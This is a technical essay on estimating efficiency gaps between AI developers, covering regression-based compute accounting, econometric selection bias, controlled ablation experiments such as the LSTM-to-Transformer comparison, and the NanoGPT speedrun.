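For the smallest capable models, compute fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, with shared progress and differences between developers contributing about equally. With small developers included, the reduction is 8,000-fold. These reductions took at most 26 months in the sample, so the annual rates are at least 6× and 63×, respectively. Both are within the wide range of other estimates of catch-up progress.

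However, the 50-fold comparison ends with a special case, Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs, and the compute count excludes the larger model.

### Where the data come from

Most of the scores come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from the leaderboard run by MMLU-Pro's creators, which includes some scores that developers reported themselves. They collected the amounts of training text by hand and took estimates of model size and training text for 49 models from the website LifeArchitect.AI.

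There were far fewer than 809 separate large training runs. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 770 models derive from 211 base models, and a fine-tuned model is usually assigned its base model's compute. Fine-tuning generally adds little compute, and including it where both amounts were available made no difference to the results. But many of the small developers in the baseline probably fine-tuned another company's model, in which case the baseline partly measures how much fine-tuning raises or lowers MMLU-Pro scores.

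Fine-tuning may well lower small developers' MMLU-Pro scores, which would make every major developer look more efficient by comparison. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) fitted one scaling law to many families of models and compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. This training greatly improved instruction following, had mixed effects on knowledge and moderately lowered reasoning on average.

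Total compute also doesn't show how a developer divided it between model size and training text. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which expresses improvements made after training as equivalent increases in compute, warns that such figures are misleading when the division is far from optimal. Google's PaLM 540B, for instance, was trained on too little text for its size. A developer may also train a small model for an unusually long time so that it is cheap to run. The regression would count that choice as inefficiency, although it may save compute overall.

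The study excludes reasoning models because the data omit the compute they use when answering. Adding back the ten excluded models hardly changes the Shapley shares, though frontier progress then depends less on scale. Excluding them has a larger effect on which models count as the frontier. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 ranks below o1, an earlier OpenAI model. The comparison with Llama 2 70B therefore tracks only the best non-reasoning models.

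### Other ways to compare developers

Ruan and colleagues had already expressed differences between model families in units of compute. They calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match a given model's capability, and call this the model's Llama-2-equivalent FLOP. Dividing it by the compute actually used gives the model's efficiency gap relative to Llama 2. Benchmark scores are enough to calculate the equivalent FLOP of a closed model such as GPT-4, but not its efficiency gap, because OpenAI has not disclosed the compute used.

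Maia Polo and colleagues borrow their equation from stochastic frontier analysis, a branch of economics that measures how far producers fall short of the best attainable output. Each model family has a separate efficiency term for each of three skills, which captures everything particular to the family, including data quality and later training. Knowledge depends heavily on model size and training text, while reasoning and instruction following can differ more between families. In this model, a developer has several efficiency gaps, which a single benchmark score combines.

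More recent models also specialise. On a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than the single capability scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On a benchmark with images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. A comparison based only on coding would therefore make Anthropic look more efficient than Google, and one based only on images could reverse the order.

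A newer measure, from *InfiX-V1* (2026), a paper on cheaper model training, rates a training recipe by its "intelligence per compute":

η = (1 − S)^(−1/α)/C

S is the average benchmark score, between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly the compute needed for further improvement grows. The ratio of two recipes' η values is an efficiency gap, so this is the same accounting with a different curve, and it is just as sensitive to the slope. Suppose two recipes use equal compute, and one gets 20 percent of questions wrong while the other gets 30 percent wrong. The first is 58 times as efficient if α is 0.1, but only 7.6 times as efficient if α is 0.2.

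Epoch AI takes a less formal approach, asking whether developers with a tenth of their rivals' compute could make up the difference through efficiency, and concludes that they probably couldn't. It sees no reason to expect such developers to find better algorithms faster, since the companies with the most compute can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Training on a rival's outputs could reduce the compute they need several-fold, though the evidence for that is patchy.

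DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to a counterexample, because it nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. That comparison assumes o1 used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch AI calls a speculative guess. Epoch AI also considers xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. This seems to conflict with xAI's first place among large models in the regression, although the two assessments may concern different models.

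Mertens and colleagues have too few models to estimate how the gaps changed over time, so they give each developer one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. A lead may not last that long. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. If gaps open and close this quickly, a fixed effect averages over them, and some of the apparent variation between one developer's models comes from changes in its position over time.

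More recent figures are available for gaps in capability. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, since January 2026. It also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Converting such a lag into an efficiency gap requires knowing how much compute both sides used. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that scores rise 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, so an 8-point lag is equivalent to a 3.4-fold difference in compute. With the same lag, open-weight developers would be 3.4 times less efficient than the leaders if they had used as much compute, but about 3 times more efficient if they had used a tenth as much.

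## Can better methods be told apart from more compute?

Every measured efficiency gap depends on a slope, the gain in score from ten times more compute. Regressions estimate the slope by comparing models that used different amounts of compute. The estimate is right only if developers that use more compute don't also have systematically better or worse methods. But developers choose how much compute to use, and they may base that choice on knowledge of their methods that outside researchers don't have. Data on released models therefore measure total improvement fairly well, but they poorly measure how much of it came from better methods rather than more compute.

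### Inputs chosen in the light of productivity

Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*, raised this problem for ordinary firms. A farmer who knows that a field has good soil may use more fertiliser on it. An economist who can't observe the soil sees larger harvests where farmers use more fertiliser, and credits the fertiliser with some of the soil's effect. Economists call this the simultaneity problem, or transmission bias.

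Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, separate two kinds of unobserved productivity. One is known to the firm when it chooses its inputs, like the quality of the soil. The other comes as a surprise afterwards, like an unexpected machine breakdown, and causes no bias because it cannot have influenced the choice. For an AI developer, the known part is whatever it learned from small test runs before it committed to a large one. If w is that part, measured in points of capability, and e is the surprise, then

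S = a + b·log10(C) + w + e

A regression of S on log10(C) gives, in a large sample,

fitted slope = b + Cov(log10(C), w)/Var(log10(C))

Suppose the true slope is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and one of two developers has methods worth an extra 6 points. If that developer also uses ten times as much compute as the other, it leads by 21 points and the fitted slope is 21. If it uses a tenth as much, the other developer leads by 9 points and the fitted slope is 9.

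The direction of the bias can differ between inputs even in factories. Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers (2018), in *On the Identification of Gross Output Production Functions*, compared ordinary regressions with their own corrected estimates for plants in Colombia and Chile. The ordinary regressions overstated the effect of materials, which a plant can adjust quickly, and understated the effects of capital and labour. Compute has features of both kinds of input, because a developer orders data centres long in advance but can decide late how much of their capacity to give to one training run.

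The textbook reason for a productive firm to buy more inputs is also weaker here. In Solow's production function, better methods multiply output, so they raise the return on every extra machine. In the equation above, they add a fixed number of points, so the next unit of compute raises the score by the same amount with or without them. Better methods make extra compute more attractive only if a point is worth more at a higher score, which may well be true but doesn't follow from the scaling law.

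### The missing term in estimates of progress

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, applied this argument to Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models. Their equation gives every developer the same methods at any one date, so Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how much better a developer uses its training text than the average developer at that date. To keep the algebra short, the note treats the model as so large that its size no longer limits it, and sets the irreducible loss to zero. In the notation used earlier, this leaves

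ln(loss) = ln H − h·ln D − q·t − h·ε

D is the amount of training text, h is the return to more text, q is the yearly improvement from methods, and q/h is the rate of algorithmic progress. A regression on D and time t omits ε, which captures differences between developers' methods. If developers with large D also have high ε, the estimate of h will include some of the benefit of their methods.

Whitfill proves that, in a large sample,

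sign of the error in q/h = −sign of Cov(ln D, ε)

The regression understates progress if better methods go with more data and overstates it if they go with less. The theorem assumes that datasets have grown, that more data helps, that methods have improved, and that the covariance is greater than −V, where V is the variance of ln D around its trend over time.

The proof also gives the size of the error. Let γ be the yearly growth of ln D and c the covariance between ln D and ε. Rearranging Whitfill's result gives

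estimated q/h + γ = (true q/h + γ)·V/(V + c)

The estimate of the total yearly fall in log loss, q + γ·h, is correct because ε has no trend by construction. Only the split between data and methods is wrong. Overestimating h makes q too low, and the calculation then divides this low q by the overestimated h.

Whitfill finds the sign of c hard to predict. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best data engineers and the best algorithms, which would make c positive. To show how c could be negative, Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model. If Anthropic's methods were good enough to win with a modest dataset, and it cared only about being first, it would have no reason to pay for a larger one.

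To estimate how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. They set true progress at 45 percent a year, roughly half the study's estimate, and h at 0.37. Differences in methods were drawn at random, unrelated to the date, and their correlation with dataset size was varied, with 1,000 runs for each value. At a correlation of 0.5, the regression estimated progress at 16.5 percent a year. At −0.5, it estimated 93 percent. As annual factors, these are about 1.2× and 2.5×, against a true 1.6×. The results depend heavily on how much developers' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume, so Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

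The note also contains a clue about the real sign. In controlled training runs, where the methods stay fixed and selection cannot occur, h is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 while holding q fixed would cut q/h by a factor of nine. In their central fit, total progress would fall from 2.6× a year to about 1.2×, and the halving time would lengthen from under nine months to more than four years.

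Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two values of h could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. There is a further reason for doubt in Whitfill's own algebra. If selection had pushed h down from 0.37 to 0.04, it would also have pushed q up, because the total is fixed. The corrected value would be

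q = 0.036 − 0.33·γ

This is positive only if datasets grew by less than about 12 percent a year. The simulation results imply that they grew about 2.6-fold a year, which would mean that methods were getting worse. Selection this strong would also mean that a developer with ten times more text than the trend predicts used it about one-eighth as efficiently. Some selection is plausible, but it is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.04 and 0.37. The ninefold figure is better read as a sign that the regression's slope is unreliable than as a correction.

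### What a wrong slope does to the gaps

Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.789 for all models, 1.096 for the smaller half of the major developers' models, and 0.467 for the larger half. The table keeps the full-sample differences in log-odds and changes only the slope used to convert them into compute factors.

| Difference in log-odds | Slope 1.096 | Slope 0.789 | Slope 0.467 |
|---|---|---|---|
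| Shared progress, 0.692 | 4.3× | 7.5× | 30× |
| DeepSeek over small developers, 0.282 | 1.8× | 2.3× | 4.0× |
| OpenAI over small developers, 0.805 | 5.4× | 10× | 53× |
| Microsoft over small developers, 1.407 | 19× | 61× | 1,030× |

The largest gaps vary most across the table. Microsoft's advantage varies by a factor of more than 50, while DeepSeek's varies by a factor of just over 2.

In practice the differences in log-odds would change too, since a regression with another slope would credit a different part of each score to compute. For two developers released at the same date, the full calculation is

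M = 10^(lead in score/b)/(ratio of their compute)

Changing the slope can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, developer P led Q by 3 points using four times the compute. With a slope of 15 points, Q was 2.5 times as efficient as P. With a slope of 10, Q is only twice as efficient, and with a slope of 5, the two are equal. Below that, P is more efficient. A flatter slope makes gaps larger between developers with equal compute, but when their compute differs, it favours whichever developer used more.

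### Compute that grows with time

The slope is also hard to estimate because compute and release date rise together. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1× a year. If every developer had followed that trend exactly, compute and release date would carry the same information, and no regression could separate their effects. Developers do depart from the trend, so the slope can be estimated, but only from those departures. Selection biases the estimate through these same departures, because they reflect developers' own decisions.

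The results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show the problem clearly. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. If k is the gain in capability per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, the yearly efficiency factor is roughly

e^(0.55/k)/4.1

A regression across all models that ignores the date gives a k of 0.22, which the formula converts to 3× a year. The average k within Meta's Llama families is 0.168, which gives 6×. The regression that includes both compute and date implies a k of about 0.12, which gives more than 20×. These rates are close to the paper's estimates of 2.7×, 6× and 20×. Nearly all the disagreement between those estimates is therefore about the value of k, and very little is about how fast models have improved.

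The Llama slope is probably the best of the three. If it is right, the slope from the regression with a date is too flat. This could happen if developers with better methods tended to use less compute at any given date, which would agree with the direction of Whitfill's clue. But random errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope, so this is weak evidence about developers' behaviour.

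Economists met the same difficulty when they studied research spending. *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level* (Griliches and Mairesse, 1984) compared 133 large American firms. Firms with more research capital were clearly more productive, but the relationship almost disappeared within the same firm over time. One explanation the paper gives is that research capital, physical capital and the time trend rise together within a firm, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

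### Models that nobody releases

*The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (Olley and Pakes, 1996) addresses another source of bias. Deregulation and new technology had caused many American producers to enter or leave the industry. Unproductive plants are more likely to close, so the plants that remain in the data are an unrepresentative sample.

AI developers can similarly withhold a disappointing model. Suppose the true slope is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and half of the training runs at each size use good methods and half use poor ones. Small runs score 140 or 120, and runs with ten times the compute score 155 or 135. If developers release only models that score at least 130, the small models on the market all score 140, and the large ones average 145. The measured slope is then 5 instead of 15, because the small models trained with poor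 methods were never released.

Such a release threshold makes the slope too flat, which exaggerates shared progress and any gap between developers with similar compute. It should matter less for the hundreds of models from small developers on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. It may matter more for the largest companies, but measuring its effect would require their records of unreleased runs.

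### Comparing models from the same developer or family

Adding an effect for each developer, as Mertens and colleagues do, removes one form of selection. If Google's methods were always better than Meta's by the same amount, and Google used more compute for that reason, the developer effects would absorb the difference, because the slope would come only from comparisons between models from the same developer.

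A fixed developer effect leaves the slope biased when a developer's methods change and the change influences how much compute it uses. A company may test several recipes on a small scale and save its largest run for the best one, which makes the slope too steep. It may also use an enormous run to compensate for a recipe that has stopped improving.

Firm effects have often worked poorly in economics, for this reason and one other. Ackerberg and colleagues report that firm effects often produce implausibly low estimates of the return to capital, perhaps because they magnify the effect of errors in the data. For example, suppose log10 of compute has a standard deviation of 1 across all models but only 0.5 among one developer's models, and the recorded figures are typically wrong by a factor of two. Random errors of that size would reduce the estimated slope by about 8 percent across all models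 and by about 26 percent within developers. Some compute figures for AI models are much less accurate. The one for DeepSeek-V3 is probably about 18 times too high because it counts all the model's parameters.

Comparing models within one family is stricter. These models differ in compute largely because the developer wanted several sizes, so the comparison removes most of the selection as long as every size uses the same recipe. A small model distilled from a larger one would break that assumption, which is why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate. Including them adds Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and changes the result only from 6× to 5× a year.

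Ruan and colleagues estimate a separate slope for each family from a very small sample, often just three to five models. Maia Polo and colleagues instead assume that all families share the same slopes and differ only in efficiency, so a single model is enough to place a new family. If the slopes actually differ, this assumption creates a false efficiency gap. The slopes for Meta's families alone range from 0.12 to 0.20. A capability difference of 0.3 units is equivalent to 12 times more compute at a slope of 0.12 and 4.5 times more at 0.20.

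Griliches and Mairesse, in *Production Functions*, saw the same pattern in decades of research on firms. Economists trying to avoid simultaneity had moved to "thinner and thinner slices of data", which made their other problems worse. The preferred estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses twelve models from one company, which is a very thin slice. Family comparisons are still the best remedy for released models, but their error bars need to allow for quite different slopes in other families.

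### Using investment to reveal productivity

Olley and Pakes proposed a method that lets a firm's productivity change every year. It assumes that, among firms with the same capital, a more productive firm always invests more. An economist who observes capital and investment can then work backwards to productivity:

1. Write productivity as an unknown function of capital and investment, and put that function into the regression in place of the missing term. This gives the effect of labour.
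2. Split this year's productivity into the part that last year's productivity predicts and a surprise.
3. Use the fact that this year's capital was ordered last year. The firm could not have known about the surprise when it ordered, so the two should be unrelated. The effect of capital is the value that makes them so.

Levinsohn and Petrin changed the method in 2003 by replacing investment with an input such as electricity or materials. Many plants invest nothing in a given year, so investment is a poor guide to their productivity, but nearly all use electricity.

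Ackerberg and colleagues found a flaw in the first step of both methods. If a firm also chooses its labour based on its capital and productivity, those two things fully determine its labour. Labour then doesn't vary independently, so the regression cannot isolate its effect. They instead estimate the effects of all inputs together in the final step. This still relies on assumptions about when firms make decisions. It also assumes that investment or materials always rise with productivity, and that productivity is the only unobserved difference that influences them.

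AI developers are unlikely to meet the last two conditions. If a researcher inferred the quality of each developer's methods from its spending on data centres, a rich company with mediocre methods would look productive, because that spending also depends on a company's access to capital, its other businesses, its supply of chips and its government's rules. Whitfill's hypothetical contest between Anthropic and xAI violates the other condition, because the company with better methods spends less. The estimators also need many firms observed over several years, while Mertens and colleagues estimate separate effects for only ten developers.

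Gandhi and colleagues show that these methods need extra information, such as differences in an input's price, when output depends on an input that firms can adjust freely. Their alternative infers the input's effect from the share of revenue the firm spends on it. This doesn't work for AI either, because a model's capability has no market price and a developer's revenue depends on much besides its latest benchmark score.

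The timing assumption is more promising. A company that ordered its chips in 2024 could not have based the order on a method it discovered in 2025. A researcher who knew the dates of orders and discoveries could look for changes in capacity that came too early to be a response to new methods. However, benchmark tables contain neither date, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips can still decide how to divide it between training runs after discovering a new method.

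### Chip rules and delivery delays as instruments

An instrument is something that changes a developer's compute but affects its score in no other way. Comparing developers that it affects with others that it doesn't gives

slope = difference in score/difference in log10(compute)

where both differences are the ones that the instrument causes. Whitfill recommends finding an instrument but doesn't name one. For ordinary firms, the usual candidate is the price of an input. Ackerberg and colleagues warn that firms may pay different prices because they buy different qualities, or because the price falls for those that choose to buy more. Large AI developers also negotiate their own terms with suppliers.

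Export controls on advanced chips clearly affect compute, but they fail the other requirement because they also affect methods. A developer with fewer chips has a strong incentive to find methods that save compute, but it also has fewer chips for the experiments needed to find them. Suppose a rule cuts a developer's compute tenfold, which should lower its score by 15 points. If the developer recovers 5 points through better methods, the estimated slope is 10, which is too flat. If the loss of experiments instead lowers its score by another 5 points, the estimated slope is 20, which is too steep. The controls also apply to whole countries, so a comparison would mix their effect with every other change that affected Chinese and American developers differently.

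Delivery delays are a better candidate. If a supplier unexpectedly ships late and the developer goes ahead with a smaller run, only compute changes, because the developer's methods are largely settled by then. But the developer may wait instead, which changes the release date and gives its researchers more time. A late generation of chips would also affect many companies at once, which again makes compute hard to separate from date. The useful delays are those that hit one developer shortly before a run it could not postpone. Finding them would require private delivery schedules, and a handful of cases would give a wide margin of error. Controlled experiments avoid this search by setting compute directly, but they work at a smaller scale.

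### Separating inefficiency from noise

Even with the right slope, the remainder for each model combines real differences in methods with luck and measurement error. Stochastic frontier analysis, which Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt introduced in 1977, tries to split it. The idea, as *Mixed Frequency Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) puts it in a study of weather and firms, is that the error in a production function also contains a firm's distance from the best attainable output. For AI models,

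S = a + b·log10(C) + v − u, with u ≥ 0

The line is now the frontier, the score that the best methods would give. Noise, v, can raise or lower a model's score, but inefficiency, u, can only lower it. If the noise is symmetric, a long tail of low scores is evidence of inefficiency. The estimator infers how much of the spread each one causes from the shape of the tail and the assumed distributions of u and v.

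This would be useful for the 41-fold range of efficiency that Mertens and colleagues find among models from the same developers, which could come mostly from skill or mostly from error. But errors in AI data are probably not symmetric. An overstated compute figure like DeepSeek-V3's makes a model look inefficient, so such errors produce the same tail that the method treats as inefficiency. Training on material close to a benchmark's questions instead creates a tail of high scores. If that tail is longer, the standard estimate of inefficiency can be zero.

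Maia Polo and colleagues, who borrow their equation from this literature, don't separate inefficiency from noise. Doing so wouldn't correct a biased slope, because the standard way of separating them assumes that inefficiency is unrelated to the inputs. That assumption still fails when a developer uses more compute because its methods are poor.

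## What do controlled training experiments show?

In a controlled experiment, a researcher trains models with an old and a new method over the same range of compute and changes nothing else. Because the researcher sets the compute instead of the developer, it cannot depend on the quality of the methods, which removes the selection bias described in the previous section. Most methods tested this way save little compute. The Transformer is the main exception, and its advantage over older designs grows with scale. However, the academic experiments use less than a hundred-millionth of the compute used to train a frontier model.

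### One method at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred, which the paper dates to 2012–2023. They began with ablations, experiments that swap one component of a model for an older version. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version of it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

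A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) had a compute factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order had a factor of 1.44, and normalising the data before each attention step instead of after it had a factor of 1.87. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast training adjusts the parameters, made less than a 5 percent difference.

Multiplying these factors does not give a reliable combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once to build a "Retro" Transformer, multiplying the separate factors gave a combined gain of 3.43×, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. An old component fits badly among new ones, so ablations overstate how much its replacement contributed.

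The total gain over the LSTM, the standard language-model design before the Transformer, was 6.28× at this scale. For improvements that are hard to test in small models, Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates of 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 6.28× gain gives about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

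They also found that papers proposing a method report much larger gains for it than later papers do when they use it as one of several baselines. Even in an experiment, a researcher can tune a new method more carefully than the old one.

The ablations make some of the gaps in the regression of Mertens and colleagues harder to explain. Almost every major developer in that data uses Transformers, and four later refinements together improve efficiency by only 1.33×. A 61-fold advantage would have to come mostly from something else, such as training data, untested methods or errors in the compute figures.

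### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues next trained models of many sizes, with LSTMs of up to 11 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM was about 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at roughly 3 × 10^16. The modern and Retro Transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at nearly the same rate.

A scaling law shows why the advantage grows. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is k·C^(−s) for the old method and m·C^(−r) for the new one. If the new method uses compute C, the old method reaches the same loss with

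(k/m)^(1/s)·C^(r/s)

The compute factor is this amount divided by C, so it is proportional to C^(r/s − 1). The factor is the same at every scale if r and s are equal, but if r is larger, it grows without limit as C increases, and the improvement is a scale-dependent innovation.

The other large gain comes from dividing compute differently between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the newer rule but did not measure it. As compute grows, the two rules' recommendations converge and then diverge, so following the older rule wasted much compute only in large training runs.

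Extrapolated to the compute of a frontier model in 2023, which the study puts at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gains are as follows:

| Source of the gain | November 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 725× | 352× |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 89 percent of the original total and 88 percent of the revised one. The abstract of the version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives 6,930×. The original version extrapolates to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and a total of 21,400× for 2025. The Transformer accounts for 68 percent of that total, and Chinchilla's rule accounts for most of the rest.

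If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the same inventions would have raised efficiency by a factor of only about 155. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that part of the measured progress comes from using older inventions at larger scale. It also means that the size of an efficiency gap depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

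Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the extrapolation heroic. The experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, and at less than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the results extend to 10^23. The strength of the scale dependence could change over those five orders of magnitude.

Small errors also compound over such a long extrapolation. The gaps of 6.3× and 26× imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Extending this trend to the 2023 frontier gives roughly 5,900×. If the second gap were 20× instead of 26×, the result would be only about 1,700×. Gundlach and colleagues fit their curves to many training runs, which helps, but their revised sensitivity checks still give totals from 485× to 35,860×. Spread over eleven years, that is 1.8× to 2.6× a year, so the annual rate is much less uncertain than the total.

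The extrapolation can be partly checked at an intermediate scale. For 2017, when the Transformer appeared, it gives an advantage of about 91×. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP, using translation results from the original Transformer paper. The models it was compared with in that original paper were not plain LSTMs, so the figures need not match, but the comparison suggests that the extrapolation is somewhat high.

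Tuning could also explain part of the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They gave each design the same tuning effort and obtained a Transformer exponent of 0.094, within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from an earlier study, but they accept that better settings might improve the LSTM. Similarly, SGD, an older training algorithm, looked far worse than its successor Adam for training Transformers until researchers found settings that made it perform nearly as well.

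The study provides little evidence about data quality and excludes post-training. Ho points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

Steven Byrnes makes a related objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The original total came within a factor of about three of Ho and colleagues' estimate despite leaving out several methods, including those for handling long texts, so Byrnes infers that something in the accounting must be slightly off. A reader of the post listed many untested methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, including Muon, an optimiser (the rule for updating parameters during training) that the reader valued at about 2×. A co-author of the study replied that these innovations matter but fall outside the study's scope,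 which ends in mid-2023 to match Ho and colleagues' data. The reply is fair, but it means that the 88 percent share may not hold for later progress.

Some omitted evidence would strengthen the case for scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models with a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. By contrast, another study that Forethought cites found that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce and eventually hurts when it is plentiful.

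There are too few released models to settle the question of scale dependence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not test for it because its starting models did not span enough orders of magnitude.

### Methods that fail in small models

Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent advances, which give similar gains at low and high compute, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even make the model worse at low compute but help more at high compute. They classify the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention (in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones) as compute-dependent.

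They then trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. Compute-independent methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. Compute-dependent methods performed worse than the baseline in the smaller model and about the same in the larger one. This trend is in the predicted direction, but no compute-dependent method clearly beat the baseline at either size, so the claim that these methods give a large advantage at greater scale still rests on the published literature.

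If a developer's best methods work only in large models, a cheap, small-scale replication would make that developer look inefficient. Henry Josephson, one of the study's co-authors, similarly argues in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances have historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed dataset, as fast as possible, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

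Training time can fall even when training compute doesn't, because better software can run the same operations faster. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) used AI tools to estimate the number of operations used in each record run. Nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations, and other improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1. But the starting code was already well optimised for its hardware, so the records don't include earlier software gains.

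The annual rate depends on the period over which the gain is spread. A factor of 31 in 22 months is about 6.5× a year. But the contest started from a recipe that resembled GPT-2, from 2019, and the early records mostly applied techniques that others had published since then. By METR's classification, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6× a year. This is the better figure for the field, because the contestants did not have to discover most of what they used.

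The speedrun rate is also close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach interpolates from the earlier experiments for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. But the two agree less closely over 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover. The experiments predict a total gain of 2.85× for that period, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×.

The contest keeps the dataset fixed, so it excludes better data. Gundlach estimates that including better data, and better use of it, would add roughly another factor of 10 and raise the rate to about 2.2× a year. That estimate relies on uncertain details of GPT-2's training and on a single benchmark. Comparing training costs captures improvements in methods, data and hardware together. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reports matching the full-size version of GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 originally.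 That is a fall of 2.5× a year. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in the roughly 600-fold total, which would leave about 1.9× a year for methods and data.

Some speedrun gains carry over to larger models. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, use the Muon optimizer, which came out of the contest. Gundlach also finds similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. Other tricks probably work only at one size, as the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has acknowledged.

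The list of records also omits failed attempts, which can be numerous. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks on a related track that counts training steps. The best result took 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

### What a comparison of two developers would require

These experiments compare methods rather than whole developers, so they don't directly measure the efficiency gap between two developers. To do that, a researcher would need both developers' complete recipes, including the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and rule for dividing compute. The researcher would train each recipe at several scales, with equal effort on tuning, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The loss would have to be measured per byte of text, because developers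 split text into tokens differently.

Training both developers' recipes on the same data measures the efficiency gap due to methods alone. If each recipe is instead trained on its own developer's data, the result is the combined gap from methods and data. For example, if developer P needs a third of Q's compute on shared data but a sixth when each uses its own data, P's methods contribute a factor of 3 and its data a factor of 2, provided that methods and data don't interact.

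Existing work covers parts of this design. Porian and colleagues (2024) replicated the scaling results of both OpenAI and DeepMind on the same datasets and traced the disagreement to a few causes, such as how OpenAI counted parameters and handled the start of training. Their study comes close to a two-developer experiment, but only for the decision about how to divide compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that, at the 2023 frontier, a developer that followed OpenAI's rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one that followed DeepMind's.

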